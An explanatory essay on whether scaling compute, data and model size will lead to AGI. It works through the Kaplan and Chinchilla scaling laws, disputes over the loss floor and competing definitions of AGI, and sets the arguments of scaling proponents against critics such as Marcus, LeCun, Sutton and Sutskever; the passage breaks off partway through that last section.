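# Will scaling keep producing progress toward AGI? The case for, the case against, and the case that nobody knows

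## What is being scaled, and what a limit would be

Scaling means improving AI systems by using more computing power, more data and larger models, rather than by changing the method. It has driven much of the field's progress since about 2019. Researchers disagree about whether it can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly defined as AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some expect that it will, some think scaling has already exposed what current methods cannot do, and some think nobody can yet tell where progress will stop.

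Current methods use large neural networks, mostly transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers first train a network to predict text and other data, then improve it by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing what works.

### The quantities that developers scale

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Training sets the parameters' values. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions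 or trillions of tokens.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. A machine that performed a quadrillion operations a second would take almost 19 years, so developers run thousands of chips at once.

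Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, receives a score for each attempt, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time someone runs it. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more compute per question and often answers better, with no change to its parameters.

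The field came to rely on scale within a few years. GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many with much the same design. Work by Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom were then at OpenAI, helps explain why scaling up looked like a sensible investment. When they held a model's size fixed and changed its shape, even by a factor of 40 in the ratio of width to depth, its prediction error changed by only a few percent, whereas size, data and compute mattered a great deal. GPT-4 followed in 2023, but OpenAI kept its size secret. From 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers put increasing compute into RL and long chains of reasoning, and the resulting "reasoning models" brought further large gains. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that over the past year the later training stages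 have started to match and even overtake general pretraining in compute. Scaling mostly meant bigger pretraining runs in 2020, but anyone who claims in 2026 that it has stalled has to specify which use of compute they mean.

### Loss and the scaling laws

The idea that more input brings predictable improvement rests on loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69, and one in seven gives 1.95. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so an average loss of 1.95 is a perplexity of about 7. A model with that perplexity is about as unsure as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

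Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute. In a power law like this, increasing the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, cut it by about 11%. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer could therefore train a few small models and extrapolate to estimate how well a much larger one would predict text before paying to train it.

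Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss curve had to level off somewhere, because a pure power law falls toward zero and no person or model can predict every next word. They also noticed that their laws became inconsistent at large enough scales, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. The two laws crossed near a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, at a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that transformer language models might reach their best performance around there, give or take a factor of ten in scale. The crossing required only about one and a half times the 5.9 × 10^23 operations worked out earlier, and developers have long since passed it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss beside OpenAI's. Both curves were still falling, though losses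 on different data are not exactly comparable and better methods account for some of the fall.

Two years after the first scaling laws, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) re-examined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. The earlier advice was that, with ten times more compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had kept the same for runs of every length. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.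 Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

From the same runs they fitted a formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text.

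For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the penalty for size is 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, so the penalty for data is 0.163. Adding the floor gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly so that parameters and tokens each grow 3.16-fold, the loss falls to 1.86. With a hundred times the compute, it falls to 1.81. The first tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05, and together they halve the distance to the floor. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1, with the floor at 5.4. Whether such small falls in loss bring large gains in ability is a separate question.

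### How uncertain the floor is

The floor of 1.69 is an uncertain estimate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colors off a published chart. They fitted the same formula again and got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They found two problems with the original constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded them, and restoring the dropped digits lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.92, about a fifth of the improvement expected from ten times the compute. The larger problem was that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed.

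| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Under the published constants, a model trained with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would still be half as far above the loss floor as Chinchilla is. The refitted floor is slightly higher than that model's predicted loss, so under the refitted constants no amount of scaling could reach that loss. Both sets of constants come from the same family of training runs.

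The formula's advice on how to divide a compute budget held up better than its estimate of the loss floor. Besiroglu and colleagues found an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the rule of growing model size and data in equal proportion survives the fitting errors.

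More careful fitting does not solve the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and considered every version of the formula that fit them at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extrapolated each version to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread comes from the standard procedure's imperfect search, but on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) similarly finds that the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well, but that its predictions for larger models get worse the further those models are beyond the ones used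 in the fit.

E may also reflect more than the unpredictability of text. If transformers had a shortfall that no increase in model size or data could remove, it would add a constant to every loss, and the fit would include that constant in E. A developer therefore cannot tell from E alone whether the floor comes from language or from the method.

### Three things that "limit" can mean

Developers reach an input limit when they run out of data, chips, power or money. The usual example is good human-written text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust it later this decade. The scaling law could still correctly predict the effect of training on another ten trillion tokens, but developers would not have those tokens.

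Diminishing returns means that each further unit of input produces less improvement than the last, as in the table, though improvement never stops. For loss this is hardly in dispute, because loss follows a power law, which by definition has diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues said so in 2020, though people sometimes report it as a new discovery that scaling has begun to fail.

A ceiling of the method is a level of ability that current methods cannot pass however much input they get. Long-term memory is a plausible candidate. Most models' parameters stay fixed after training, so a model does not retain what it processes in use, and making it larger does not change that. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten groups of human mental abilities, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

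These are easy to confuse. With the same published constants, if the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without end, the penalty for size vanishes, the penalty for data stays at 0.163, and the loss flattens out at 1.85. Someone who saw only the flattening curve could reasonably mistake this input limit for a ceiling of the method, but more text would bring the loss below 1.85.

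A bending curve also doesn't imply that inputs are about to run out, or that some ability will stay out of reach. If a developer can multiply compute a hundredfold every few years, the distance to the floor halves every few years, which most people would call steady progress. Whether the developer can do so depends on factories, power stations and investors, which the formula doesn't cover. Equally, a plentiful supply of chips isn't evidence of what the next hundredfold increase in compute will achieve.

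Evidence for a ceiling is the hardest to find, because a missing ability looks the same today whether it will appear next year or never. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, GPT-4 also scored zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems without a learned routine. GPT-5 scored seven, so treating the first zero as a ceiling in 2023 would have proved wrong within about two years. The zeros for memory storage may or may not rise in the same way, and two models are too few to tell. A steadily falling loss does not rule out a ceiling either. Loss is an average over a great deal of text, so a model could entirely lack an ability that next-token prediction barely needs without a noticeable effect on its loss.

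The Chinchilla formula also has no term for RL or inference compute. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so even firm evidence that pretraining loss had reached its floor would not show how much the later stages could add.

### What counts as AGI

Whether any of these limits matters depends on how far away AGI is, and people who argue about AGI often mean different things by it. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term in 2001 for the title of a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that someone else had already used it. The term's meaning has changed since then.

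Much of the confusion comes from mixing up how broad a system's abilities are with how good they are. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If breadth is the test, scaled-up pretraining passed it years ago, and the question of whether scaling can produce AGI is largely settled.

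OpenAI's test is much more demanding. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the company's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on it as the arrival of AGI, though the launch materials made no such formal claim. Under the Charter's definition, the evidence has to come from jobs done without supervision, so neither loss nor exam scores can settle whether a system is AGI. The definition also does not exclude manual work.

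François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, objects to counting skills at all. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes his argument, a developer can give a system skill through enough training data without giving it general reasoning. He instead measures how efficiently a system picks up new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. This measure nearly decides the question against scaling in advance, because more data raises a model's skill and its experience together. But a bigger model could improve the score even if a bigger dataset could not, since Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples than small ones to reach the same loss. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human-based definitions altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful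 way.

Two similar definitions of AGI can lead to opposite conclusions about whether scaling could reach it. Genewein and colleagues call a system AGI if it reaches the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they set at 100% on a scale divided equally among ten groups of abilities, so excelling in one group cannot make up for a gap in another. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both are now old models. Suppose current methods could not provide long-term memory storage, one of the ten groups. Scaling could then never take a model past 90%, so it would not be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues. The same model might still count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, whose definition requires only "most" tasks.

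## The case that scaling will lead to AGI

People who expect scaling to produce AGI usually start from the history of AI, in which simple methods with a lot of compute have repeatedly outperformed clever ones. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known account of that history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that in 70 years of research, general methods that exploit computation had been the most effective by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of it can do little except build human knowledge into the system. But over slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the rest.

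The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. Search, combined with learning from self-play, also prevailed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Built-in knowledge helped at first in these fields but later limited progress. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much compute is added.

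That claim is about which kinds of method work best. Sutton did not predict that any particular network would become AGI if scaled up enough, and R&D World reports that he has since sided with the critics of large language models.

In 2017 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, had already gone further in a private memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose published part of it in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Amodei argued that intelligent behavior mostly takes "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity" and a suitable training process. He compared this to making snowflakes, which form on their own at the right temperature, pressure and humidity but can't be assembled with tweezers. Several early OpenAI employees told Roose that the memo convinced them scale mattered more than they had thought.

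The fullest public statement of this case is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote after GPT-3 came out. He had expected the returns from scaling to start diminishing at around 100 billion parameters. Instead, GPT-3 stayed on the trend at 175 billion and could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen used the phrase "blessings of scale" for the pattern in which the weaknesses of small networks disappear once the network, the data and the compute are large enough. His strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the training data.

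Gwern also explained why predicting text might require intelligence. A model first learns the easy regularities, such as letter frequencies, spelling and which words occur together. Learning these removes most of the error, and what remains comes from rarer, harder cases. Suppose a model has to guess between "he" and "she" in a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream that is roughly seventy characters long. A blind guess adds one bit of loss (0.69 on the scale used earlier), or less than 0.02 bits per character averaged over the sentence. So an error that any reader would notice barely changes the loss, and mistakes about who is alive or what a freezer does to ice cream change it even less. People predict English with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that a model could match that only by getting all these things right, so the last small reductions in loss should bring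 the most valuable abilities.

He had long found this argument unconvincing because he thought the necessary training might take more text than exists, or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because the trend had held, but he knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, or who could predict them for the next model. He also overstated the fall in loss. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but his figure for GPT-2 was in bits and his figure for GPT-3 used natural logarithms. In the same unit, the fall is about a quarter. The correction arguably helps his case, since the same jump in ability came with a smaller fall in loss.

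### The argument as premises

Set out step by step, the case runs roughly as follows:

1. Performance has improved with scale over many orders of magnitude.
2. The inputs can keep growing for years.
3. Developers have so far got past each obstacle that critics named.
4. Nobody has shown that any ability is out of reach.

Conclusion: further scaling will probably produce AGI.

The first premise is an observation and has the most support of the four. Part of that support comes from the scaling laws for loss. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total, and models kept improving throughout. Amodei sees the same pattern in RL. In February 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that scores on mathematics contests rise with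 the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic finds this across a wide variety of tasks. Each tenfold increase in training time therefore adds about the same number of points, so returns diminish here too. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for RL comparable to the ones for pretraining, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

The second premise is an extrapolation. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times more compute per dollar, 2.5 times more spending, and algorithms that need a third of the compute for the same result. The product is about 11, which they round down to ten. If the trends last until the end of the decade, "effective compute" would grow a thousandfold. Only the first two trends are scaling in the strict sense, and they give about 50-fold growth over three years, with the rest coming from better algorithms. Genewein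 and colleagues add that current methods may equally well reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

The third premise is a looser observation. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of fiction, generalized poorly to other text, and that training GPT-2 on a broad range of internet text largely fixed this. In January 2026, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, about fears of a slowdown. Hassabis gave a similar answer about data. He saw some truth in the worry that it was running out, but said there was still plenty of room to get more from existing data and architectures.

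Taken literally, though, the premise is false. Hassabis said in the same interview that continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it gains experience, "has not been cracked yet". The record supports a more modest claim, that no obstacle has yet stopped progress overall. Developers also got past some obstacles by adding techniques, such as long chains of reasoning, and it is debatable whether those count as successes of scaling. Amodei counts RL as one because his 2017 hypothesis covered RL and any other training objective that can keep absorbing compute. Someone who thinks of scaling as bigger pretraining runs would not count it.

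As for the fourth, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Using that finding as a forecast assumes that any unknown barrier would have shown itself by now, and no theory says which abilities a network of a given size can have. Amodei's remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the level of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. RL needs scores, and nobody can quickly score a novel. He is still "almost certain" of getting there, because he already sees training on verifiable tasks improve performance on tasks that are hard to verify.

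Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because none of them specifies how much more scale AGI would take. A few years of current trends would supply a thousandfold increase in effective compute, but if AGI takes a trillionfold increase, the inputs would run out first, even if performance kept improving as predicted. The argument is an induction from a long run of successes, and it is persuasive mostly because people who predicted the trend would fail have such a poor record. Gwern noted that from 2014 to 2016 respected experts routinely explained why brute force could not work, and that few of them revisited those forecasts afterwards.

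### Scale alone, or scale plus new techniques

In the strong version of the view, scaling current methods will be enough alone to reach AGI. In the weak version, AGI takes scale plus new techniques arriving at the usual pace, so a shortage of ideas could delay it even with unlimited chips. (Gwern used "weak scaling hypothesis" for something narrower, a belief he attributed to DeepMind in 2020 that researchers would have to invent the parts of a brain one by one and then scale each part.)

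OpenAI's Greg Brockman comes closest to the strong version. In April 2026 he told Big Technology, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models can go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI". R&D World quotes him as saying that he is "70 to 80% there", and that within a couple of years AI will handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, while remaining "jagged", or very uneven. That target excludes physical work and allows for odd failures.

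Brockman said more in September, when Thompson (2026) spoke to him before the launch of GPT-6 Astra for *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. According to Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he described Astra as the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He also said that OpenAI staff had spent part of the year writing "skills" to show models the right way to do things inside the company, but that these made Astra worse because it found better ways by itself. This is only one company's anecdote, but it is what Sutton would have predicted.

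Amodei leans toward the strong version but hedges more. He told Patel that he still holds his 2017 hypothesis. A model also learns temporarily from its context window, the text it can take in at once, and Amodei thinks a million tokens can hold the equivalent of days of human learning. He thinks this, pretraining and RL together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he isn't sure. He gave that outcome a 90% chance within ten years and about even odds within one to three. If continual learning does turn out to be necessary, he sees a good chance of solving it within a year or two. By September he was telling CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that the exponential was getting steeper, which he called a warning sign "that we need to slow down".

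Hassabis makes a weaker claim than either. He told Kantrowitz that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. But he was sure that large foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers scale today, will be a key component of AGI, and he sees debate only over whether they will be the only key component. He also sets a much higher bar for AGI than Brockman does. For him, AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with a theory like general relativity, and physical skill too.

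In January Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October he had become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he told the Wall Street Journal, in a profile reprinted as Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, that he expected AGI within two to three years. His forecast had shortened by far more than the nine months that had passed, so presumably he now expects the missing innovations to come quickly.

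Hassabis counts as a believer in the weak version only if the ordinary flow of progress includes one or two big innovations. Genewein and colleagues find that algorithms have become more efficient mostly through many small changes, and much less through breakthroughs like the transformer. This supports the view that small improvements will be enough, but it gives less support to Hassabis, who is waiting for larger advances.

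All three men have a commercial interest in AGI looking close. Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $20 billion according to Forbes, Anthropic has just gone public according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and Hassabis is a senior executive at Google's parent company. Results that outsiders can check therefore deserve more weight than a company's confidence about models it has not released. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei was already making it in 2017, before language models earned anyone much money.

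### If a new method is needed after all

Scott Alexander thinks the case for AGI arriving soon holds even if current methods have a limit. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how big a change that would have to be. His list of landmarks includes neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chains of reasoning (2024). Skeptics usually want to go back to just before the transformer, or at most to replace part of deep learning.

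Alexander then estimates the wait using Lindy's law, which says that something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so by this rule the next advance of that size has an even chance of arriving within nine years. The chance that it arrives within a third of the elapsed time is one in four. That is three years for an advance like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. People who expect language models alone to reach AGI expect it at around the same time.

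The past pace of discovery only partly supports this. The gaps on his list since 2010 are seven, five and two years, but the last two items are smaller than the earlier ones, and recent developments tend to look more important than they will in 20 years. The gap before 2010 is 43 years. Someone applying the same rule in 1977 would have given even odds of a breakthrough by 1987 and then waited until 2010. The rule gives a wait that long a probability of a little under one in four, so this doesn't refute it. The pace also depends on which landmarks are counted. Reinforcement learning is missing from the list, though Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described one of its central algorithms in the 1980s.

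We have a decent reason to think that the long gap won't recur. Gwern cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because it lacked computing power. If researchers in those decades lacked hardware more than ideas, the wait should be shorter now that the hardware exists. Alexander adds that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, which he thinks more than makes up for the easy discoveries having already been made. But his 25% is the chance of any advance as large as the transformer. The chance of an advance that supplies what AI still lacks for AGI must be lower, and lower still if AGI requires two such advances.

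He also expects that if language models stalled, developers would spend a few months trying out proposals they already have for new methods, after which "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time went into scaling up, and the data centers now exist.

How much a new method would gain from current models depends on whether it adds to them or replaces them. OpenAI trained the reasoning models of 2024 on top of existing language models and kept everything those models had learned. R&D World quotes Brockman as saying that better pretraining still makes every later step easier. The kind of memory system Hassabis wants could also be added to existing models, and then Alexander's figure of a few months is at least plausible once someone has found it. Gwern regarded even the transformer as mainly a gain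 in efficiency, and thought older recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time, would probably have worked with enough compute.

A replacement would keep much less. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants models that predict an abstract summary of what happens next, rather than the next word or pixel as current models do. According to Transformer, a robot running an early version followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. Such a system could use the same chips, power stations and video, but its developers would have to train its parameters from scratch and find out by experiment whether it scales. Sutton's examples are replacements of this kind. When search won at chess and statistical methods won at speech recognition, the new systems used little of the knowledge that earlier researchers had spent years encoding.

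## The case that scaling has already shown the limits of current methods

LeCun is one of several well-known researchers who think the field will have to replace its current methods. According to Transformer, he said before leaving Meta in 2025 that nobody would get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", or large language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Rich Sutton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agree, but the four disagree about what is missing. They all claim that current methods have a ceiling. Other critics focus more on cost, arguing that spending more on compute is becoming a poor way to improve ability, which could be true even if current methods had no ceiling.

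### Marcus: reasoning that stays unreliable

Marcus made his best-known case in 2022, when GPT-3 was still the most famous language model. He argued that networks trained on text pick up statistical patterns without learning to reason reliably, so however large they became, they would keep making mistakes that no careful person makes. He also thought people read too much into the word "law". Scaling laws summarize the training runs researchers have tried so far. They can stop holding, as can Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

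Reliability matters most in long tasks, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. So Marcus is right about a ceiling only if the error rate stops falling at some point, not just if it is too high today.

In another early post, Marcus listed several ways scaling might fail. One was that it could run into limits on inputs such as electricity. He cited an estimate, from a manuscript he was helping to write, that scaling up to master BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, would take over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. He also wrote that some important tasks "might simply not scale". His example was a test of implied meaning, in which a model has to recognize that "I wore gloves" is a way of saying no to "Did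 you leave fingerprints?" Current chatbots handle that example easily. His general claim could still be true, but it is hard to test because it doesn't depend on any one example.

Marcus has not changed his mind. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), he wrote that he had always said scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". That is true under most definitions of AGI, but it would also be true if scaling were a year away from succeeding. His better evidence is that insiders seem to be starting to agree with him. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just bet that researchers would find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on older recurrent networks. Marcus also lists Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun among those who no longer support pure scaling.

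But someone can want a better architecture without thinking the present one has stalled. Later in 2026, after an OpenAI model had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, Altman told an audience at Stanford that betting against scaling language models seemed "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He also granted that language models still seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring good judgment. Altman and Hassabis both seem to hold the weak version of the case for scaling, and neither has adopted Marcus's view.

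Marcus has long favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind. Developers start with a knowledge graph, a map of facts and the relations between them, in a field such as medicine. They turn paths through the graph into practice problems that take several steps to solve, then use these to train a small model that specializes in the field. A more general model splits up each question and sends the parts to the right specialists. Belova and colleagues think current models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding because those fields have exact abstractions to learn from. If so, their specialists should beat a giant general model in medicine or law. Sutton's history of AI is a reason to doubt this, because the design depends on people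 building in knowledge.

### LeCun: text without a model of the world

LeCun accepts that language models are useful. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that they handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence, because they don't understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. Mathematics and code are sequences of symbols, so the mathematical results of 2026 are weak evidence against his view. If he is right, text-trained models should stay poor at predicting the consequences of physical actions, however large they grow.

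LeCun backs this up with arithmetic, reported in Vietnamese in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, which at three bytes each comes to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and vision carries about two megabytes a second to the brain. LeCun puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though these figures give about 115. Either way, the child has taken in more data than the model, and of a different kind.

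The comparison is weaker than it looks. Most of what a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so a byte of vision probably carries much less new information than a byte of text. Children born blind also learn to understand the world. And if models need visual data, developers could add video and keep scaling, as they already do.

LeCun answers that last point by arguing that predicting video the way models predict text doesn't work. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because there are only tens of thousands, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Much of what a camera records is also unpredictable. *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), a statement from AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, gives this as the reason generative methods do badly on camera data.

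His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a camera films a car approaching a junction lined with trees. A generative model has to predict every pixel of the next frames, including the flutter of each leaf. A JEPA uses two networks instead:

1. An encoder turns the video so far into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. A predictor uses that representation to predict the representation of what comes next.
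3. The training program compares the prediction with the representation of the frames that actually followed, and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.

The encoder can therefore omit the leaves, since including them would only make the prediction worse, and keep the car's position and speed. It could also give every scene the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers have to add a safeguard against that.

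A model like this can be used for planning if its predictor also takes a possible action as input. Before acting, the system can then predict the outcomes of several actions and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal. Transformer notes that for now this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. Supporters hope it will extend beyond physical tasks to jobs such as launching a product in a new market, where people break a distant goal into smaller steps.

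Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun's startup, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, when it was less than three months old. AMI's success would not necessarily count against the case for scaling, because some of the people who believe in scaling are building world models too. Google DeepMind said in early 2025 that it would make massive generative models that simulate the world, which directly tests LeCun's claim that the generative approach is wrong. The result also matters more under some definitions of AGI than others, since Brockman's leaves out physical work.

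### Sutton and Sutskever: models that learn badly

Marcus wants more built-in structure, but Sutton thinks language models already depend too heavily on human knowledge because developers train them on human text. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen when it acts and then finds out whether it was right. A language model in use can't learn from its mistakes this way because developers freeze its parameters after training. Sutton expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, and he would count that as another instance of the bitter lesson.

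Sutton argues that learning by imitation has a ceiling, because people have written only so much. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this, because in that stage of training a model tries things and is scored on the results. Altman's argument from the disproved conjecture is also relevant, since a model that settles an open question has found something that was not in its training text. So starting with imitation does not limit a model to the level of the people it imitates. However, Sutton's point about frozen parameters stands, and developers still choose most of the tasks.

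A system can learn from experience and still learn slowly. A reporter for Transformer logged 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a license in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars also learn from experience, but they have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

That gap is Sutskever's main concern. He told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this fundamental. His record makes his criticism hard for believers in scaling to dismiss. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, before founding Safe Superintelligence (SSI).

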